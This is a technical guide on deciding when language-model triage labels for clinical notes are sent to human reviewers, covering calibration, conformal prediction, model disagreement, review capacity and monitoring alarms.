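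*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates, as a language model's always are. A safer method is to calculate the total cost at several thresholds on labelled notes, as in the example, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. With this method, the confidence scores only have to rank the notes well. The survey also describes using separate thresholds for different labels, which helps when the scores are more reliable for some labels than for others but requires more labelled data.

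Low confidence is a better sign that a note is ambiguous than that it is unfamiliar. According to the survey, most classifiers that learn only to tell labels apart cannot detect when an input is unlike their training data. A misfiled invoice might therefore get a confident triage label, so the software needs a separate check of the document type.

### Checking calibration on edge cases

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Language models tend to be overconfident. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that substantially fewer than 90% of the answers with confidence above 90% may be correct.

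Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence scores, the probabilities that models wrote in their answers and the probabilities they assigned to the answer tokens, using six open models (now old) and five medical datasets. The token probabilities were nearly always better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, especially for small models and when one of the two possible answers was rare. The written probabilities were mostly round numbers such as 80% or 90%. Some were below 50%, meaning the model had assigned a lower probability to the answer it gave than to the other one. Both kinds of probability were often extreme even when the answer was wrong.

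A system can look calibrated overall but be badly overconfident on edge cases. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ordinary notes and 200 edge cases, and looks only at labels with at least 95% confidence:

| Group | Labels with at least 95% confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Edge cases | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| All | 860 | 818 | 95.1% |

All 60 edge cases should have gone to a person, because accepting a label on these cases has an average cost of 30, compared with 5 for a review. This holds even allowing for the small sample (the 95% confidence interval for the 70% is 57% to 80%). A 95% threshold appears to work only when judged by the combined accuracy.

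The usual summary measure, *expected calibration error*, can hide this problem too. Testers sort the answers into bands of confidence and calculate:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

If the average confidence in the table is 97%, the gap is about 2 percentage points for all notes and 27 for the edge cases. *When Confidence Fails* adds a simpler measure, the share of all answers that are both wrong and confident. In the example, this is 24 of 1,000 ordinary notes (2.4%) and 18 of 200 edge cases (9%). Testers should calculate both measures for each group.

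*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found a gap between confidence and accuracy in a small pilot. GPT-4.1 nano had to decide whether invented patients probably had Alzheimer's disease or memory problems caused by depression. On the 108 trials with a right answer, it was correct 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78%, so it was underconfident overall. But when the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer's and some findings pointed to depression, it was right on only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Those nine trials included five of the model's seven errors, but they came from only three cases with three prompts each, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

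A model can be underconfident on one type of document and overconfident on another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections when extracting drug names, side effects and similar items from 1,000 official US drug labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were both overconfident when extracting findings from 100 chest X-ray reports.

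The worst category was findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain, with phrases such as "cannot exclude". In this category, 31% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 44% of Llama's were correct. No confidence threshold could bring the error rate among accepted items down to 10%, so all of these findings would have gone to a person.

Their results on drug labels show why using one threshold for every section is risky. Overall, 2.3% of the extracted items were wrong, as judged by another model, so a rule that allowed up to 5% errors accepted every item. In the section on use in children, however, about 26% were wrong. That section supplied less than 2% of the items but about a fifth of the errors.

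Shrestha and Kim's thresholds also fell slightly short on new data. Using half of the items from the X-ray reports, they chose the lowest threshold that kept errors within 10%. On the other half, about 12% to 13% of the accepted items were wrong. A threshold that just meets its target on one set of notes can miss it on another by chance, so teams should aim for a lower error rate than they need and check the result on new notes.

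A separate threshold is useful only for groups that software can recognize before anyone knows the right answer, such as notes of a certain type, in a certain language or with hedged wording. If it can't recognize a group of edge cases, the team may need a higher threshold for every note.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label, and makes the set large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. A note with one plausible label could go through automatically, while a note with several goes to a person. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual method:

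1. Set aside *n* labelled notes that the model has not trained on. These are the calibration notes.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model thought the true label unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the *k*-th as the threshold.
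5. For a new note, score every label in the same way and return all those with a score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration notes and an acceptable error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.82, the software returns every label with a probability of at least 0.18. For the note about the infected forearm, suppose the model gives the four triage labels, from self-care to emergency-referral, probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.15. The set then contains schedule-visit and urgent-clinician-review. A nurse would choose between them, but could still pick a label outside the set.

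The method works because the new note comes from the same source as the calibration notes. If all 100 scores were sorted together, the new note's score would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the set includes the true label.

The sets include the right label 90% of the time however bad the model is, but with a poor model, many contain too many labels to be useful.

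#### What the guarantee covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over notes like those used for calibration, so a test set full of edge cases is the wrong calibration set for ordinary notes. The guarantee also no longer holds if the hospital changes its model, prompt or mix of patients, until the team calibrates again.

A method can meet its target on average while always failing for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always include the right answer for group A and never for group B, they still meet the 90% target.

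The result also depends on which notes are in the calibration set. With 99 notes, the true share of label sets that include the right label will usually be between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the notes that get a single label, although those are the ones a hospital would process automatically. Suppose 600 of 1,000 notes get one label and 400 get several. The method allows about 100 sets to miss the right label. If all the misses were among the 600, only 83% of the automatic labels would be correct. Testers therefore need to measure the accuracy of single-label sets directly.

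Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction in their study of abstention on medical exam questions. Accuracy was lower when the prediction sets were larger, and they suggest using set size to decide when a model should abstain. But removing a key fact from a question enlarged the sets relatively little, so set size may be a weak signal that a note lacks information, even if it is useful for detecting general difficulty.

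#### Too few examples of a rare label

A team can ask for 90% on each label separately by calculating each label's threshold from only the calibration notes that have that label. This would prevent a good average from hiding poor results on emergencies, but it needs enough examples of each label. With too few, *k* is larger than *n* and there is no *k*-th score to use. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026), which doesn't concern medical text, gives the rule that the threshold is then infinite, so the label is always in the set.

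| Calibration notes with the label | *k* for a 90% guarantee | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | None, so every set includes the label |
| 8 | 9 | None, so every set includes the label |
| 9 | 9 | The highest of the 9 scores |
| 26 | 25 | The second highest of the 26 scores |
| 99 | 90 | The tenth highest of the 99 scores |

The minimum is 1/α − 1 notes, which is 9 for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Meeting the minimum doesn't make the threshold reliable. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports that with ten examples, there is about an 11% chance that the sets will include the label less than 80% of the time when it is correct.

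This is a serious limitation for a classification with thousands of codes. Most ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV are so rare that separate thresholds would put them in every set, and no reviewer could use a list that long.

With one shared threshold, the sets are smaller but less reliable for some labels than for others. In a test on photographs, Ding and colleagues found that the sets included the right answer 89.8% of the time on average, but only 50.8% of the time when the right answer was "water jug". As a compromise, they propose grouping labels with similar scores and giving each group its own threshold. The guarantee then applies to the group as a whole, and labels with too few examples to group get the shared threshold. The rarest codes still have no guarantee of their own, so it may be safer to send a note to a person whenever a rare code is among the search results.

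### When two models disagree

A case could also go to a person when two models disagree, which doesn't require a confidence estimate from either model. Zhou and Li tested this on the 300 messages in their May 2026 triage study.

They first measured *under-triage*, or giving a message a less urgent label than it should have. GPT-4o mini, with twelve examples in its prompt, had the lowest rate at 5.3%, or 16 messages. It gave one of the two most urgent labels to 62 of the 63 messages that needed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher macro-F1 but gave one of those labels to only 55 of them. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing urgent cases might therefore prefer GPT-4o mini.

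Zhou and Li call under-triage severe if the label is at least two levels too low, and the four best language models had no severe cases. But GPT-4o mini recognized only 16 of the 26 emergencies and labelled the other 10 urgent-clinician-review, so patients who needed immediate care could have waited up to 48 hours. The severe rate also appears to be based on only those 26 emergencies, in which case the true rate could be as high as 11%. The published confidence interval is 0% to 0% because it was calculated by resampling the same messages, none of which had a severe error.

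They then simulated a system with two models. If both returned the same valid label, the system accepted it. Otherwise, it sent the message to a clinician. Across five pairs of models, clinicians received 32.0% to 42.7% of the messages, nearly all because the models disagreed, since invalid outputs were rare. Only 53.8% to 59.9% of the labels that the models agreed on were correct.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the pair with the highest accuracy on agreed labels, show where the errors were:

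| Label both models gave | Messages | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 72 | 66 (92%) | 6 |
| Schedule-visit | 41 | 26 (63%) | 15 |
| Urgent-clinician-review | 59 | 14 (24%) | 45 |
| Emergency-referral | 20 | 9 (45%) | 11 |
| All agreed labels | 192 | 115 (60%) | 77 |

This pair sent 108 of the 300 messages to a clinician. In the simulation, which assumes the clinician labels every message correctly, a quarter of the 300 still had the wrong label.

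At least half of the 77 errors made a message seem more urgent than it was. All 11 wrong emergency labels did so. At most 17 of the 45 wrong urgent labels could have been for emergencies, so at least 28 also overstated the urgency. Such errors mostly waste clinicians' time. The six wrong self-care labels are more worrying, because people who needed care were told to stay at home.

Zhou and Li conclude that agreement on self-care might be safe to accept if someone audits it, but that urgent and emergency labels should always go to a person. That is sensible, but the evidence for accepting self-care labels is still thin. With costs of 5 and 100, only one of the five model pairs exceeded the 95% threshold. That pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 46 of the 47 messages that both labelled self-care, and one error in 47 is compatible with a true error rate of about 10%. Accepting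 only those labels would leave 84% of the messages for people to read.

The figures may not carry over to a real clinic. Zhou and Li used keywords to include more urgent messages than usual, and two researchers who were not clinicians settled the reference labels. The models were also small or fairly old. Stronger models might agree on the right label more often, but any two models can still make the same mistake.

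### How many notes people can review

A hospital has to compare the number of notes it sends for review with the time its staff have to review them. Suppose it receives 2,000 notes a day, a review takes three minutes, and each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews.

| Share sent to a person | Notes a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 400 | 20 | 4 |
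| 36% (the pair in the table above) | 720 | 36 | 6 |
| 84% (accepting only agreed self-care labels) | 1,680 | 84 | 14 |

If the hospital sends 720 notes a day to five reviewers, who can finish 600, the backlog grows by 120 notes a day. After five days the backlog equals a full day's work, so a new note waits a day before anyone opens it. The reviewers could keep up by spending two and a half minutes on each note instead of three, but they would probably miss more.

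A long queue can also make reviewers less careful if most of its labels are right. The team can measure this by adding a few test notes with known wrong labels to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. If the reviewers' error rate rises from 5% to 15%, they make 108 mistakes on 720 notes instead of 36. By the cost rule, the threshold for sending them a note should then fall from 90% to 80%, because each review prevents fewer errors.

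*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows that passing too many cases to a reviewer less accurate than the system can lower overall accuracy. The reviewer was a second model, which was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the first. Passing on the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, but passing on half of all answers lowered it to 87.7%. A clinician with too little time per note could have a similar effect.

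When staff time is limited, the software should first send reviewers the notes with the highest expected cost of error, rather than every note below a fixed threshold. If the notes that just miss review have an expected cost of 12 each and a review costs 5, the hospital has good reason to hire another reviewer.

Notes without a usable answer have no urgency label to sort by, so someone should glance at them early in case one describes an emergency.

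Reviewers should also read a random sample of the accepted labels, because the model's confident mistakes don't appear in a queue of doubtful notes. At 20 notes a day, they would read 300 in 15 working days. If all 300 labels were correct, the error rate among accepted labels would probably be below 1%.

### Running the system safely

#### Missing answers stay missing

Software must never turn a missing answer into "negative" or "no". A yes-or-no field needs a third value for "no answer" and a record of the cause, and every program that reads the field has to handle the third value.

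A daily count can catch notes that disappear, as the unmatched orders did at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Each note should have an accepted label, be in the review queue, or have been handled by a person. If 2,000 notes arrived and only 1,995 fall into one of these groups, someone needs to find the other five.

#### Testing after every change

The team should rerun a fixed test set whenever the model, prompt, parser or provider's filter changes, as Anthropic's filter did in August 2026. The team should also run it on a schedule, since providers may change a filter without notice.

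The team should compare the results note by note, because a new version can correct errors on ten notes and introduce errors on ten others without changing the average. It should also recalculate the confidence thresholds, because a new model may be equally accurate but more confident when it is wrong.

#### Alarms for each kind of failure

An alarm on the total number of failures can miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose a filter normally blocks 1% of 2,000 notes a day, or about 20. The team sets an alarm at 34, a total that would occur by chance about once a year. The filter then changes and starts to block 20% of the 50 daily notes from an addiction clinic, leaving them without an answer. The total rises only to about 30, so the alarm doesn't sound.

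A separate alarm for the clinic would catch this. At the normal rate, the filter would block three or four of the clinic's notes a week, so the team could set the alarm at ten. After the change, the count would probably reach ten within a day or two.

The team needs a separate alarm for each class of unusable output, since a rise in truncations and a fall in refusals could cancel out in the total. It should also break the counts down by label and by patient group, including age, language and clinic. An unusable output has no label, so the breakdown by label has to use the labels that reviewers assign later, which is another reason to review these notes quickly.

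A sudden fall in abstentions can be a warning too. If they drop from 5% to 1% after an update, the notes may have become clearer, but the model has more likely started to guess. The same applies if the share of emergency labels falls without an obvious reason.

Before launch, the hospital should decide who responds to an alarm and what they can do. They might go back to the previous version, switch to another model the hospital has tested, or send every note from the affected group to a person until the team finds the cause.
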